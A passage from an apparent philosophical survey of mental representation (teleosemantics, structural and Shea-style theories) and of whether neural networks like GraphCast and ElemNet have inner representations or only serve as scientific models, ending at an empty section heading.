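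Neither relation is representation, because neither allows for error. Suppose a cell in a cat's brain fires at 95% of the dogs the cat meets, but also at 20% of the horses it meets at dusk, when their outlines are unclear. Suppose also that 1,000 encounters at dusk include 100 with dogs, 100 with horses and 800 with other things, and that the cell fires at 1% of the other things. It then fires 95 + 20 + 8 = 123 times. The firing raises the probability of a dog from 10% to 95/123, or about 77%, but it also raises the probability of a horse from 10% to about 16%, so it carries information about both animals.

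The cell may represent dogs and be mistaken about the horses, or it may represent "dog or horse at dusk", in which case all 20 firings at horses are correct. The first reading is more natural, but nothing in these figures supports it over the second. If anything, they favour the second, because the probability that a firing marks a dog or a horse is 115/123, or about 93%. Adding the causes of the remaining errors to the list would remove those errors too. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, after the logician's name for an "either … or" statement.

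Choosing the strongest correlation doesn't help identify what a brain state represents. Adding alternatives to a condition never makes it less probable, and Shea notes that a brain state usually correlates best with other brain states nearby. An animal may also rely on a weak correlation. If a faint rustle makes a predator only slightly more likely, fleeing can still be worthwhile because staying could be fatal.

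Another idea is to count only the causes that operate in good conditions, which would exclude horses at dusk. Martínez traces this approach to Dennis Stampe and illustrates it with the tree. The number of rings gives the tree's age if the climate was normal, but a tree that has survived severe droughts and fires may have too few. A botanist dating trees can decide what counts as normal, but nobody decides this for the cat's brain, so the theory needs some fact about the cat that settles it. Even the restriction to good conditions would not handle every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a man whose talk about his childhood dog reminds a friend of a childhood cat. The talk causes a thought about a cat, but the friend hasn't mistaken the talk for a cat.

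### What a state is for

Teleosemantics explains how an inner state represents in terms of biological function. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped ancestral animals survive and so explains why animals have hearts. Pumping is therefore the heart's function, and a heart malfunctions if it can't pump, but not if it thumps quietly. In most versions of the theory, functions come from natural selection or a similar process, so nobody has to intend them.

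Suppose that the cell's firing makes the cat run up a tree, and that this helped ancestral cats survive by escaping from dogs, while running from horses did them no good. On this account, the cell represents dogs, because cats have it as a result of escaping from dogs, not horses. Firing at a horse is therefore an error. This would be true even of a cat that lived beside a stable and hardly ever met a dog, because the cell's function depends on what happened in the past rather than on what happens most often now.

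Dretske's later theory combines function with information. A state represents what it has the function of indicating, and it can acquire this function when an animal learns. Shea describes an animal that gets a peanut whenever it reaches to the right after a light comes on. The light's connection with a peanut on the right explains why the animal learned to reach that way, so the inner state it acquired by learning represents a peanut on the right.

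Dretske also saw that a state's function may not settle what it represents. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that respond to the Earth's magnetic field and guide them down to the low-oxygen mud they need. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to their death instead. If the magnets' function is to indicate low oxygen, the bacteria have misrepresented their surroundings, but if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, the magnets are working correctly. Both functions fit the bacteria's history, because the bacteria found the mud by following the field.

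### The frog and the speck

A frog snaps at almost anything small, dark and moving, which in a pond is often something to eat. Fodor argued that natural selection can't determine whether the frog's visual state represents flies or small, dark, moving things, because if the two always went together, snapping at one was exactly as useful as snapping at the other. The standard reply is that selection depends on causes, and two things can go together although only one is a cause. A heart both pumps and thumps, for example, but only the pumping helped animals survive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why this reply doesn't settle the frog's case. Ancestral frogs caught their prey because it was small, dark and moving, and survived because it was nutritious, so both properties were causes of their success.

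Ruth Millikan, who published the first full teleosemantic theory in 1984, argues that what a state represents depends on its consumer, the system that uses it. In the frog, the consumer is the prey-catching system, whose function is to feed the frog. That system fed ancestral frogs only when there was food where they snapped. The state therefore represents frog food, and a frog that snaps at a plastic pellet misrepresents the pellet as food.

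Karen Neander looks instead at what the frog's visual system evolved to respond to. The system has never been sensitive to nutritional value, which is invisible, so evolution can't have selected it for that sensitivity. On Neander's account, the state therefore represents something small, dark and moving, and it is correct about the pellet even though the pellet isn't food. The state can still be wrong. For example, a frog with damage to the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs.

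Critics argue that Millikan's theory makes the content of a frog's inner state too specific. A fly doesn't help a frog if it carries a disease or if a crow is waiting beside it, so the state might have to mean "food that is not infected, with no crow nearby". Millikan can exclude gravity and oxygen, which also helped the frog, because they don't vary with the frog's state, but it is less clear that she can exclude the absence of a crow for the same reason.

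The visual system responds to both the speck and the light reflected from it, so Neander's theory has to explain why the state represents the speck rather than the light. Neander answers that the system evolved to respond to the light as a means of responding to the speck. The same reasoning might apply to the bacteria, though Neander's account is meant for sensory and perceptual states. It doesn't cover a thought about tomorrow, because tomorrow doesn't cause the thought.

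Paul Pietroski invented a species called the kimu to show how theories of mental representation can disagree. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause. They enjoy the state, so they climb a hill every morning to see the red sunrise. The mutation spreads only because the climb happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Millikan accepts that, on her theory, the state means "fewer snorf this way", even though the kimu may never have seen a snorf and would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. On Neander's theory, the state represents red.

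Part of this dispute is about what the content has to explain. Millikan's content, food, better explains why frogs have the habit of snapping and why it normally keeps them alive. Neander's content, something small, dark and moving, better explains which objects set off the snapping. It is more useful to vision scientists, who usually assume that the brain registers an object's visible surface before anything hidden. Millikan's theory is also harder to apply to brains more complicated than a frog's. Shea points out that signals in the brain run forwards, backwards and sideways between many areas, and it is often hard to find a separate part that counts as the consumer.

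### Swampman and the need for a history

If functions come from evolution, a creature's inner states can't represent anything unless the creature has the right ancestors. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, an exact physical copy of him. Friends and family would notice no difference in how the copy, Swampman, talked and behaved. But Swampman has no evolutionary history, so on the usual teleosemantic view it has no beliefs and perceives nothing, which many people find hard to accept.

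Defenders of teleosemantics have tried to weaken the intuition. Dretske imagined a storm in a junkyard that happens to assemble a replica of an old car, but with a fuel gauge that doesn't move with the fuel level. People might call the gauge broken, but nobody designed it to measure anything, so it isn't failing to do anything. Millikan and Neander compare representation to water. A liquid that looked and tasted like water but had a different chemical composition would not be water, however strongly people felt that it was. These replies are less persuasive about experience. If Swampman has a sensation of red, then presumably something seems red to Swampman, and that looks like representation.

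Shea accepts that Swampman represents nothing at first but denies that this would last. People refer to representations to explain why behaviour succeeds or fails, and when Swampman is created, his behaviour has no standard of success yet. Shea illustrates this with two monkeys that lightning has just created. One reaches accurately for any grape it sees, and the other always reaches 15 degrees to the right of it. Neither is making a mistake, because nothing has yet made getting grapes the purpose of its reaching. Over time, the grapes the first monkey eats keep it alive and reinforce its habit of reaching for them. Its reaching then has the function of getting grapes, so a miss counts as a failure. The second monkey's habit brings no such benefit.

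The reply makes content depend on a history short enough to fit within an individual's life. It also explains learned abilities better than evolution can. A child who claps because clapping makes a parent smile has learned a behaviour with a specific purpose, though no ancestor was selected for making that parent smile. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, note that the reply also matters for large language models, because they have not evolved biologically and a theory that relied on evolution alone would have trouble explaining how they could represent anything.

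Accounts that require only a short history still make what a state represents depend on the past. Rosa Cao observes that historical accounts fit poorly with the practice of neuroscientists and psychologists, and with intuitions about Swampman. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya object that an animal's past can't affect what its brain does now, and that only an outside observer could know the past well enough to say what a state represents. That observer would need representations too, which would bring back the regress.

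The regress follows only if somebody has to know the history for the state to have content, and teleosemantics doesn't require this. Hearts had the function of pumping blood before anybody knew what they did. The objection about causes is more serious. Shea answers that the present mechanism explains how an animal gets a grape, while the animal's history explains why it has a mechanism that gets grapes. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya also require that the system itself be able to discover its error, as a person can on finding that the snake is a rope. This rules out simple relays, but it may also rule out the frog, if the frog never finds out that the speck was not a fly.

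### Maps in the brain

Structural theories hold that inner states represent because the relations among them mirror relations in the world. A single cell that fires in response to dogs or flies has no parts that correspond to parts of its target, but a rat's place cells are more like a map. Each cell tends to fire in one place, and the activity of cells for neighbouring places is linked. When a rat pauses before setting off, the cells for places along a route can fire in sequence even though the rat has not moved.

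Suppose a rat lives in four chambers in a row, with a door between each chamber and the next, and has four place cells, A, B, C and D. Activity in each cell tends to set off a cell next to it in that sequence, so A sets off B, and B sets off A or C. There are 24 ways to pair the cells with the chambers, but only two match every pair of linked cells with adjoining chambers. In one, A to D run from west to east, and in the other, from east to west. Structure alone therefore narrows the content to two possibilities but doesn't determine which is right. A fires when the rat is in the westernmost chamber, so the cells represent the chambers from west to east.

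The main objection to structural theories is that mirroring is too easy to find. If the four cells differ in weight, their order from heaviest to lightest mirrors the order of the chambers. The same is true of any four pebbles in a river that differ in weight, and no one thinks that pebbles represent chambers. The match is harder to describe when there are more objects and more complicated relations, but someone who is free to choose the relation can always find one. Shea agrees that a theory based on mirroring alone would count far too many things as representations.

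The reply is that the animal has to exploit the mirroring for it to count as representation. The rat's brain responds to which cell sets off which and uses this to choose a route, whereas nothing in the brain responds to how much the cells weigh. This requirement also allows for mistakes. If damage linked B directly to D, the rat might look for a door from the second chamber to the fourth and find a wall. The requirement also gives the representation a direction, which isomorphism alone lacks, because the rat uses the cells to get around the chambers and doesn't use the chambers to learn about its cells.

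Using an inner map in this way resembles surrogative inference. The rat's brain can try out a route on the map before the rat walks it, much as an engineer tests a small hull before anyone builds the liner. According to Ward, one common answer to Ramsey's demand is that a state represents when a system uses it as a surrogate in reasoning about something else, and Ramsey accepts that the parts of an inner model can serve as such surrogates. But the hull stands for the liner because the engineer decides that it does, whereas the rat's map has to get what it stands for from how the brain uses it.

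### Shea's combination

Shea's own theory combines correlation, structure and function. It starts with a task function, Shea's term for an outcome that a system produces reliably and for a reason. The system must produce the outcome in response to different inputs and in different circumstances. A ball that shook itself constantly might always reach the bottom of a shallow crater, but reaching the bottom would not be a task function, because the ball would shake in the same way whatever happened around it. Natural selection, learning from feedback or a contribution to the organism's survival must also have helped to establish the outcome, or someone must have designed the system to produce it.

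The next ingredient is an internal process that achieves the outcome by exploiting relations between inner states and the world. These relations may be correlations, as with the cat's cell, or structural correspondences, as with the rat's map. The process has to work as an algorithm, meaning its steps make sense given what the states correlate with or correspond to. None of its parts has to understand the states, so the regress doesn't arise.

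Shea illustrates this with a simple machine that moves along a line. One inner quantity, r, varies with the machine's position, and another, t, sets where it will stop. The machine computes δ = t − r and moves at a speed that depends on δ, stopping when δ is zero. At first, t occasionally changes at random. If the machine happens to stop at a charger, t stays fixed from then on, so the machine has learned to return there. Reaching the charger is now its task function, and the machine will get there from many starting points.

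If the charger is at position 10 and the machine starts at 3, then t is 10, r is 3 and δ is 7, so the machine moves forward until r reaches 10. If a fault adds 2 to r, r reaches 10 when the machine is at position 8, so it stops there and its battery runs flat. The machine fails because r misrepresents its position. r also correlates with the voltage in the wire from the position sensor, probably more closely than with position. But the voltage helps explain how the machine reaches the charger only because it varies with position, so on Shea's theory r represents position.

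The same reasoning applies to the cat that runs from a horse at dusk. Its cell's activity correlates with dogs, with horses, and with the combined category "dogs or horses", but only the correlation with dogs explains how running has kept cats alive. This answers Fodor's question without appealing to the strongest correlation or to a separate consumer in the brain.

Ramsey's worry about relays needs a different answer. In a rifle, the trigger moves the firing pin, and a description of how the parts push one another leaves nothing out. When an animal reaches the same food by different routes and from different starting points, its behaviour has a pattern that is hard to see in a list of its nerve signals and muscle movements. Representations help to explain that pattern and to predict errors. For example, a visual system might first work out the colour and motion of small patches and then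 combine them to find how a whole surface is moving. A mistake about a patch should then cause a mistake about the surface, but if signals run only forwards, a mistake about the surface should not cause mistakes about the patches.

The theory combines two kinds of relation with four sources of function, which gives eight sufficient conditions for representation. Shea doesn't offer a single definition that covers them all. He argues that they belong together because reliable outcomes, a history that established them and inner mechanisms of the right kind tend to occur together in nature, partly since learning and evolution make useful behaviour more reliable. The sources of function can still conflict. A rat can learn to press a lever that stimulates the reward centres of its brain. Pressing it becomes a task function through learning, although it doesn't help the rat survive or breed.

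If a machine's states have content because somebody designed the machine for a purpose, that content depends on the designer's mind and can't explain how minds came to represent anything. Shea includes design alongside learning, evolution and survival because designed machines behave much like the other cases, but relies on those other three to explain where content first comes from.

Shea also leaves out beliefs, desires and conscious experiences, and expects them to need a different theory. So even if place cells meet all of Shea's conditions for representing the westernmost chamber, it doesn't follow that the rat believes it is in that chamber.

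## The view that these are two relations and that AI research runs them together

Duede argues that people confuse two conceptions of representation when they discuss deep learning. Neuroscientists and AI researchers mostly have a functional conception, on which a state represents something because of its role in producing a system's behaviour. A rat's place cells, for example, represent places because of what they do for the rat. Philosophers of science have a relational conception, on which a model represents a target by standing in some relation to it, such as similarity or denotation. A towed model hull represents a liner because an engineer uses it that way.

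AI researchers have reasons to think as neuroscientists do. According to a conference abstract, *Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), they took many of their methods for explaining networks from cognitive science, sometimes copying them directly. This causes trouble when the network is also a scientific model. Someone finds hidden states that help produce the network's predictions and calls them representations, in the functional sense. A scientist who is used to equations, with one symbol for mass and another for charge, may then expect parts of the network to stand for parts of the target. Duede objects that this makes networks seem to represent more than the evidence shows.

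A regression equation does have such parts. Suppose an agronomist fits the equation

yield = 1.5 + 0.008 × rainfall + 0.02 × fertiliser

to records of wheat farms, with yield in tonnes per hectare, rainfall in millimetres and fertiliser in kilograms per hectare. The number 0.008 means that an extra 100 millimetres of rain, with the same fertiliser, goes with an extra 0.8 tonnes of wheat. Kieval points out that each term of a linear model keeps a meaning of this kind even when there are too many terms for anyone to grasp at once. A single weight in GraphCast has no such meaning, because the effect of changing it depends on millions of others.

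Duede doesn't deny that networks represent their targets. The 2023 version of the paper describes them as highly idealised models. The abstract of the 2025 revision drops that description and argues that, in general, there is no good reason to think networks contain separate representations of parts of their targets, and that they represent mostly as wholes. On this view, GraphCast could represent the atmosphere even if none of its hidden states stood for a hurricane. "In general" allows exceptions, and pattern 3243 may be one, since changing it altered the strength of Hurricane Ida in the forecast.

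### Cases in which the two come apart

The agronomist's equation is a model with no inner representations. It doesn't do anything, so nothing in it can represent rain to the equation itself. A spreadsheet that evaluates the equation does do something, since it multiplies the rainfall by 0.008 as an intermediate step and the product affects the result. But if that were enough for a functional representation, every pocket calculator would contain many, which is the sort of result Ramsey objected to. The functional conception must therefore require a representation to do more than affect the output, and it is not obvious that the numbers inside GraphCast do.

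Place cells are the opposite case, because they work for the rat whether or not anybody uses them as a model. Neuroscientists can now use them to work out where a rat is, but this use has its own standard of success. Baker and colleagues discuss place cells whose activity researchers interpret as an imagined route through a maze that the animal has not experienced. A researcher who used that activity to work out the animal's present position would get the wrong answer, but the animal would have made no mistake, because the activity helps it with a possible future task. If the activity has only one content, it is hard to explain how it can mislead the researcher without misleading the animal.

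GraphCast is a model of the weather that may also have inner representations. MacMillan and Ouellette compared it with an untrained copy. That copy is not a model of the weather if being one takes more than someone calling it one, and it has no inner representations if having them takes more than correlation.

A single hidden state can even have a different target under each description. Neuroscientists use image-recognition networks as models of the visual system, and Kieval cites work that matches the layers of such networks to successive stages of visual processing in primates. For the neuroscientist, a layer stands for a stage of processing in the brain. If the layer's states also serve as representations within the network, they presumably stand for something in the picture, such as an edge or a patch of colour, since the network has never had anything to do with brains.

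A thing can represent something for people without representing anything for itself, and vice versa. This doesn't show that there are two kinds of representation, just as a letter being legible to one reader and not another doesn't show that there are two kinds of legibility.

### What ElemNet's layers show

Confusing the two conceptions does most harm when it leads researchers to treat a model-directed reading of a hidden state as a world-directed one. Duede's example is a materials study, *ElemNet*, in which Jha, Ward and colleagues (2018) trained a 17-layer network to predict a compound's formation enthalpy, the energy change when the compound forms from its elements. A strongly negative value usually means that the compound is stable. The input is a list of 86 numbers, one for the fraction of each element, so table salt is 0.5 for sodium, 0.5 for chlorine and 0 for everything else. The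 network received no information about the periodic table. Its average error was 0.050 electronvolts per atom, compared with 0.071 for the best conventional method, which used 145 expert-designed physical attributes. Both methods learned from energies that other scientists had calculated with an approximate form of quantum mechanics, so strictly speaking they were predicting the results of those calculations.

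To find out why the network did so well, Jha and colleagues fed it pure elements and recorded the hidden states at layers 1, 2 and 8. They reduced each state to two numbers, using the directions in which the states varied most, and plotted the results. In layer 1, elements from the same group of the periodic table lay close together. Hydrogen and the alkali metals even appeared in the right order: hydrogen, lithium, sodium, potassium, rubidium and caesium. By layer 8 the pattern had almost disappeared.

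Training produced these clusters, since every pure element is equally far from every other in the input. For pure sodium, the first layer computes max(0, w + b), where w is the list of weights attached to sodium and b is a list of constants shared by all elements. So sodium lands near potassium mainly when training has given the two similar weights. One would expect this if swapping sodium for potassium in a compound usually makes little difference to its energy. Jha and colleagues had removed pure elements from the training data, so the network must have learned the similarity from compounds. "The layer groups similar elements" is therefore a true and informative statement about the network.

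The evidence about compounds is weaker. Jha and colleagues also plotted one-to-one compounds of various metals with chlorine or sulphur. In layer 1, compounds like lithium chloride (LiCl) were closer to those like MgCl than to those like magnesium sulphide (MgS). But LiCl and MgCl both contain chlorine, so they are already closer in the input (0.71 apart, compared with 1 for LiCl and MgS), and an untrained network might well have produced the same arrangement. Layer 2 is more interesting because compounds like LiCl were closest to those like MgS, with which they share no element. Jha and colleagues suggest that this is because both are charge-balanced, meaning the metal gives up as many electrons as the other element takes.

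The chemists conclude that the plots demonstrate the power of deep networks to "learn essential domain knowledge without specially-designed inputs". This moves from the network to the world, because their earlier findings concern which inputs the network treats alike, while domain knowledge is about chemistry, for example that sodium and potassium belong to one family, or that atoms tend to combine so that their charges balance. The chemists supplied that knowledge themselves when they interpreted the plots. They coloured each element by its group, and they say they used their own knowledge of materials science to infer what the network was learning.

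When barium sulphide was far from calcium sulphide in layer 8, Jha and colleagues counted this as a violation of the charge-balance rule, not as a discovery about barium. They also counted the separate cluster of beryllium compounds as an imperfection. Beryllium does bond differently from the other metals in its group, so the cluster may reflect good chemistry, but only someone who already knows about beryllium could tell. The plots can't teach anybody chemistry if researchers credit the network with chemical insight where it agrees with the textbook and treat any disagreement as its mistake.

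The argument also leaves open whether the network uses the groupings. All the information about a compound passes through layer 1, so the network certainly uses something in it, but perhaps not the two dimensions in the plot. Nobody changed a hidden state to see what happened to the prediction, as MacMillan and Ouellette did with GraphCast. There is some indirect evidence that the network uses the groupings. Jha and colleagues retrained ElemNet without any compound that contained both titanium and oxygen, then tested it on 561 of them. The average error was 0.138, compared with 0.198 for the conventional method with physical attributes and 0.323 for the same method without them, so ElemNet must have carried something over from other compounds.

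*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) gives a more generous account of such successes, holding that most deep networks can generalise because of how they arrange inputs internally. This arrangement can represent a target without mirroring the usual mathematical form of its dynamics. On this account, ElemNet might contain something that functions as chemical similarity, although no part of the network corresponds to a rule in a chemistry textbook.

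ElemNet's mistakes suggest that it did not quite learn the rule for how elements combine. Among 450 million candidate compounds, it picked out NaF₈ and KF₆ as stable, though sodium and potassium normally combine with one fluorine atom each. In *XElemNet*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2024) tested a later version on 19 proportions of every pair of elements. For alkali metals with elements like chlorine, the most stable predicted proportion was close to the expected one-to-one, which they took as evidence that the network had learned how elements combine. But it wrongly predicted that boron phosphide, BP, is unstable. They attribute the error partly to the training data, which included BP₃ and B₃P, both with positive energies, but not BP. Someone applying the usual valences would still expect boron and phosphorus to form BP, so the network's answer looks more like an estimate from the two neighbouring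 compounds. These tests compare the network's outputs with chemistry, so they measure its accuracy as a model but do not show what its hidden states do.

The stronger reading has nevertheless spread. The review *Recent Advances and Applications of Deep Learning Methods in Materials Science* (2021) reports that ElemNet was found to "self-learn some interesting chemistry", including charge balance. It omits Jha and colleagues' caveat that the grouping by charge balance was imperfect.

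Jha and colleagues may have meant only that the network learns its own substitute for the attributes that experts used to supply. Their results support that claim about the network. The example is stronger evidence that the phrase "learned domain knowledge" is ambiguous than it is that anyone drew a false conclusion about chemistry from a hidden state.

There is little evidence on how common the confusion is. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (Culcu, 2025) classified five papers by their assumptions about what networks learn. Three treated the learned structures as constructions, and none as structures that exist independently in nature. That counts slightly against Duede, but one person did all the classifying, and most of the papers were about interpretability or explanation in general rather than findings in a particular science.

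### Problems with the labels

Duede's labels don't fit the two sides very well. In the loose usage common in machine learning, a state represents something if it carries information about it, which is a relation to the world and requires no function. Baker and colleagues add that a neuroscientist may show only that some cells' activity correlates with a stimulus, while readers take the word "representation" to imply that other parts of the brain use the information. Similarly, a plot of similarities in ElemNet's layers encouraged a conclusion about what the network knows. In both cases, people move from evidence of a relation to a conclusion about function, or about more than function.

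Theories of mental content also depend on relations, such as the correlation between the cat's cell and dogs. Shea's theory combines function and relation. Artiga (2024), in *Understanding Structural Representations*, says an analogy with maps is a key motivation for structural theories. Maps are undoubtedly representations, so if a mechanism in the brain works as a map does for its user, it should count as a representation too. Duede concedes in a footnote that brains probably represent in both ways.

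Philosophers of science also don't agree that scientific representation is a relation of the kind Duede describes. Giere and van Fraassen both appealed to how representations are used. Kieval observes that even the accounts based on similarity, shared structure or denotation now mostly give users a prominent role, because a model is only valuable if people can reason with it. Deflationary accounts such as Suárez's go further and describe only what people do with models. This sounds more functional than relational, although the function is the one a model has for its users.

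### Who or what settles the content

A firmer contrast is in what determines a state's content. People outside a scientific model decide what it is about, so they can change its content by relabelling its output. An inner representation gets its content from the system's own workings and history, so relabelling a diagram of a rat's brain doesn't change what the brain represents or where the rat goes.

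This contrast fits the cases better than Duede's labels do, because it allows both kinds of representation to involve relations and use. It also explains why researchers can make different kinds of mistake. The agronomist can be wrong about how much rain affects wheat, but can hardly be wrong that "rainfall" in the equation stands for rainfall, having chosen the word. An engineer who says that pattern 3243 stands for cyclones within GraphCast can be wrong about what the pattern stands for. MacMillan and Ouellette recognised this when they worried that it might respond only to rotating air.

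Kieval says that the user of a network's learned representations is the network itself, not the human inquirer. This description is useful as long as "user" means only that later layers respond to what earlier layers produce. If it meant that the network reads and understands its hidden states, it would lead to the endless series of inner readers that Shea warns about.

Trained networks complicate the contrast because people arranged their history. Jha and colleagues chose the data, the measure of error and the meaning of each input, so they helped shape what ElemNet's layers came to do. A shepherd who breeds dogs for herding decides what the dogs are for, but that decision doesn't determine which of a dog's brain cells respond to sheep, or whether they respond to sheep or only to white, woolly shapes. Similarly, Jha and colleagues decided that ElemNet would predict formation energies, but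 not that its first layer would put sodium next to potassium. They had to examine the trained network to discover that it did.

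## Views that deny a sharp separation

Scientific and inner representation could be closely connected even if different things determine what models and inner states stand for. One might depend on the other, or brains might contain models like those scientists build. Some philosophers also doubt that the content of a brain state is independent of the scientists who study it.

### A salt shaker for Madagascar

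Callender and Cohen (2006), in *There Is No Special Problem About Scientific Representation*, argue that models represent because of people's mental states. If a diner announces that the salt shaker stands for Madagascar, it does. If someone later asks for the diner's favourite island, the diner can point to the shaker, and anyone who heard the announcement will understand. On this view, a drawing represents a bridge in the same way, because the person who drew it stipulates that it does and intends others to take it that way.

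The argument extends the philosopher Paul Grice's attempt to explain what speakers mean in terms of the beliefs they intend to produce in their hearers. The same explanation works for the lanterns that Joseph Warren used to warn Paul Revere of the British advance in 1775. The two had agreed on one lantern if the British were coming by land and two if by sea. Lanterns don't require a special theory of representation, and Callender and Cohen think scientific models don't either. They add that scientists can describe the same system with a model, a sentence or a picture, and that it would be surprising if the three had nothing in common in how they represent it.

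On Callender and Cohen's view, scientific representation is very easy to explain, but only once someone has explained how thoughts represent. They leave that to philosophers of mind, on the grounds that everyone needs a theory of mental representation anyway.

Their view allows a false model to represent its target. If Warren had hung only one lantern when the British were coming by sea, Revere would have formed a false belief, but the lantern would still have represented the British as coming by land. Similarly, a standard model in genetics can represent a population of rabbits even though it assumes the population is infinite.

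The main objection is that stipulation explains what a model is about but not why anyone can learn from it. An engineer can work out a liner's drag by towing a small hull, but the diner can't find the length of Madagascar's coast by measuring the salt shaker. Contessa therefore accuses Callender and Cohen of confusing scientific representation with denotation. In *There Is a Special Problem of Scientific Representation*, Boesch (2017) argues that an individual's stipulation isn't enough even to establish a scientific representation, because a scientific community has to license the model through its practices, as it did with Lotka and Volterra's equations for predators and prey.

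Callender and Cohen reply that whether something represents is a separate question from whether it is useful. An upturned right hand has roughly the shape of Michigan, so people can point to a spot on it to show where a town is. A left hand could also represent Michigan, but less conveniently. On this view, similarity and shared structure are reasons for choosing one vehicle over another, and scientists may have other reasons too. They don't use live jellyfish as models, for instance, because jellyfish sting. So Giere's appeal to similarity and Suárez's appeal to inference need not conflict, since both can describe what makes a model useful.

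This is a good reply if a theory of scientific representation only has to explain what models are about. But most of the theories also try to explain surrogative inference, and reclassifying that problem as one about usefulness doesn't solve it. *True Griceanism* (2022) tries to repair the view by arguing that Grice's actual strategy, properly applied, can distinguish a mere symbol from a model that people learn from, and can also allow for the role of the community.

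The view implies that forecasters' intentions are enough to make GraphCast's output represent the weather. An engineer could also stipulate that pattern 3243 stands for cyclones, or for Madagascar, and for the engineer it would. But we would learn nothing about the network from this. If the pattern stands for cyclones for GraphCast itself, explaining how requires the kind of theory that Callender and Cohen leave to others. They usually assume that the basic representations are mental states, but they say their argument would still hold if they were something else. Their argument therefore doesn't rule out a network that has inner representations but no mind.

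### Models in the head

Others reverse Callender and Cohen's order of explanation and explain minds by appealing to models. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that the brain contains a "small-scale model" of the world, which lets an animal try out actions before performing them. One of his examples was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine that added together the motions of many pulleys to trace the height of the tide at a port. The machine combined regular motions as the tide does, though it looked nothing like the sea. Craik described thinking as translating events into symbols, reasoning from these to other symbols, and translating the result back into events. These steps closely resemble the denotation, demonstration and interpretation that Hughes later found in scientific modelling.

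The philosopher Robert Cummins developed the comparison in 1989, using a diagram of Galileo's. The height of a right-angled triangle stands for the time a ball has been falling, and the base stands for its speed. Because the speed increases steadily, the triangle's area gives the distance fallen. A ball that reaches 20 metres per second after two seconds has fallen ½ × 2 × 20 = 20 metres. The diagram works because its height, base and area are related as time, speed and distance are. Cummins argued that the states of a computing system represent in the same way when the steps from one state to the next match relations among the things represented.

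Paweł Gładziejewski used ordinary maps as the standard for mental representation. On this account, an inner model shares structure with its target, guides action, can be used when the target is absent, and lets the system detect its own errors. Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski argued that the shared structure helps to cause success, because an animal tends to find its way better when its inner map matches its surroundings more closely. This is the strongest reason to think that scientific and mental representation are one kind, since a match between a rat's brain and a maze would explain why the rat finds the food, just as the match between a map and a town explains why a tourist can learn from the map.

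A model seems to need a user, which is a difficulty for this view. Nobody reads the model in a rat's brain the way sailors read the curve that a tide predictor draws. Defenders can reply that something can use a model without reading it. Suppose engineers connect a tide predictor to a lock gate so that the gate opens when the predicted height reaches four metres. The gate's mechanism uses the model without understanding anything, and the gate opens late if the predictor runs slow.

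The lock gate also illustrates a distinction that Cummins drew in 1996 between a representation's content and its target. If the engineers set the predictor for Bristol but connect it to a gate in Liverpool, its content is the tide at Bristol, but its target is the tide at Liverpool, which the gate is supposed to track, so the gate will open at the wrong times. Cummins thought that a representation's structure determines its content, and that the job of the system using it determines its target. The engineers gave the gate its job, but nobody did this for the rat, so a defender of inner models has to explain the job by evolution or learning, as Shea does. Models inside and outside the head may therefore work in the same way even though different things determine their targets.

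Patrick Butlin accepts that minds contain models, but proposed in 2021 that cognitive models differ from other inner representations in their content, not their format. Butlin draws on the distinction in AI research between model-based and model-free learning. A model-free rat might store only the fact that turning left has usually led to a reward. A model-based rat would store the facts that turning left leads to the second chamber and that the second chamber contains food. If it saw somebody remove the food, it could work out that turning left was no longer worthwhile, whereas the model-free rat would have to turn left to find out. On Butlin's view, the model-based rat has a model whether its brain stores these facts as a map or as a list.

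GraphCast shows why format can be misleading. The layout of its hidden states mirrors the Earth only because engineers arranged them that way, and the untrained copy has the same layout. On Butlin's proposal, researchers would instead have to find out whether the hidden states represent how one state of the atmosphere leads to another. A pattern that meant only "there is a cyclone here" would be a representation but not, on its own, a model of the weather.

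### Too many pictures to memorise

Poldrack goes further and argues that any system that behaves intelligently must contain structured representations of the world. The argument starts from a greyscale photograph of Poldrack's cat, measuring 1,434 by 1,076 pixels. Each pixel can have any of 256 shades, so there are 256^1,542,984 possible pictures of this size, a number with about 3.7 million digits. A system that learned by storing the right response to every picture would therefore never finish. Yet an image-recognition network with tens of millions of weights can recognise a cat in a picture it has never seen.

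Poldrack's explanation is that the physical world produces only a tiny fraction of possible pictures, and that the network's design suits those. For example, a convolutional network applies the same small calculation to every patch of a picture. This works well because nearby pixels usually belong together and a cat is still a cat when it moves to the left. Animals also face too many possible inputs to learn a separate response to each. Even a fruit fly, with about 5,600 light receptors, could receive far too many combinations.

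The argument shows that a successful system needs structure, but not that the structure consists of representations. The agronomist's equation predicts the wheat yield for every combination of rainfall up to 1,000 millimetres and fertiliser up to 200 kilograms. The agronomist assumes that yield changes steadily, so the equation needs only three stored numbers to cover all 201,201 whole-number combinations. It avoids the impossible list without any inner representations. The same may be true of convolution, which is a feature of how the network calculates and not a state that stands for anything.

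Poldrack could answer that recognising a cat is much harder than predicting a yield. Moving the cat three pixels to the left changes many of the pixel values, so at some stage the network has to treat very different inputs alike. Poldrack also cites experiments in which researchers stimulated particular cells in a mouse's visual cortex, and the mouse behaved as if it had seen something that wasn't there. These experiments are better evidence of representation than the number of possible pictures, because they show a particular state guiding behaviour when what normally causes that state is absent.

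Poldrack offers a simple solution to the disjunction problem for networks. Changing a picture of a panda in ways too small for people to notice can make a network label it a gibbon. Poldrack argues that this is plainly an error, not a correct use of a label that means "gibbon or altered panda", because researchers trained the network to minimise mistakes in classifying objects.

That settles what the label means but not what the hidden states mean, because researchers never specified what those states should respond to. Poldrack's argument gives engineers reason to expect some structured states inside GraphCast, but they still have to find out which states are structured and what, if anything, those states represent.

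### The function and the gloss

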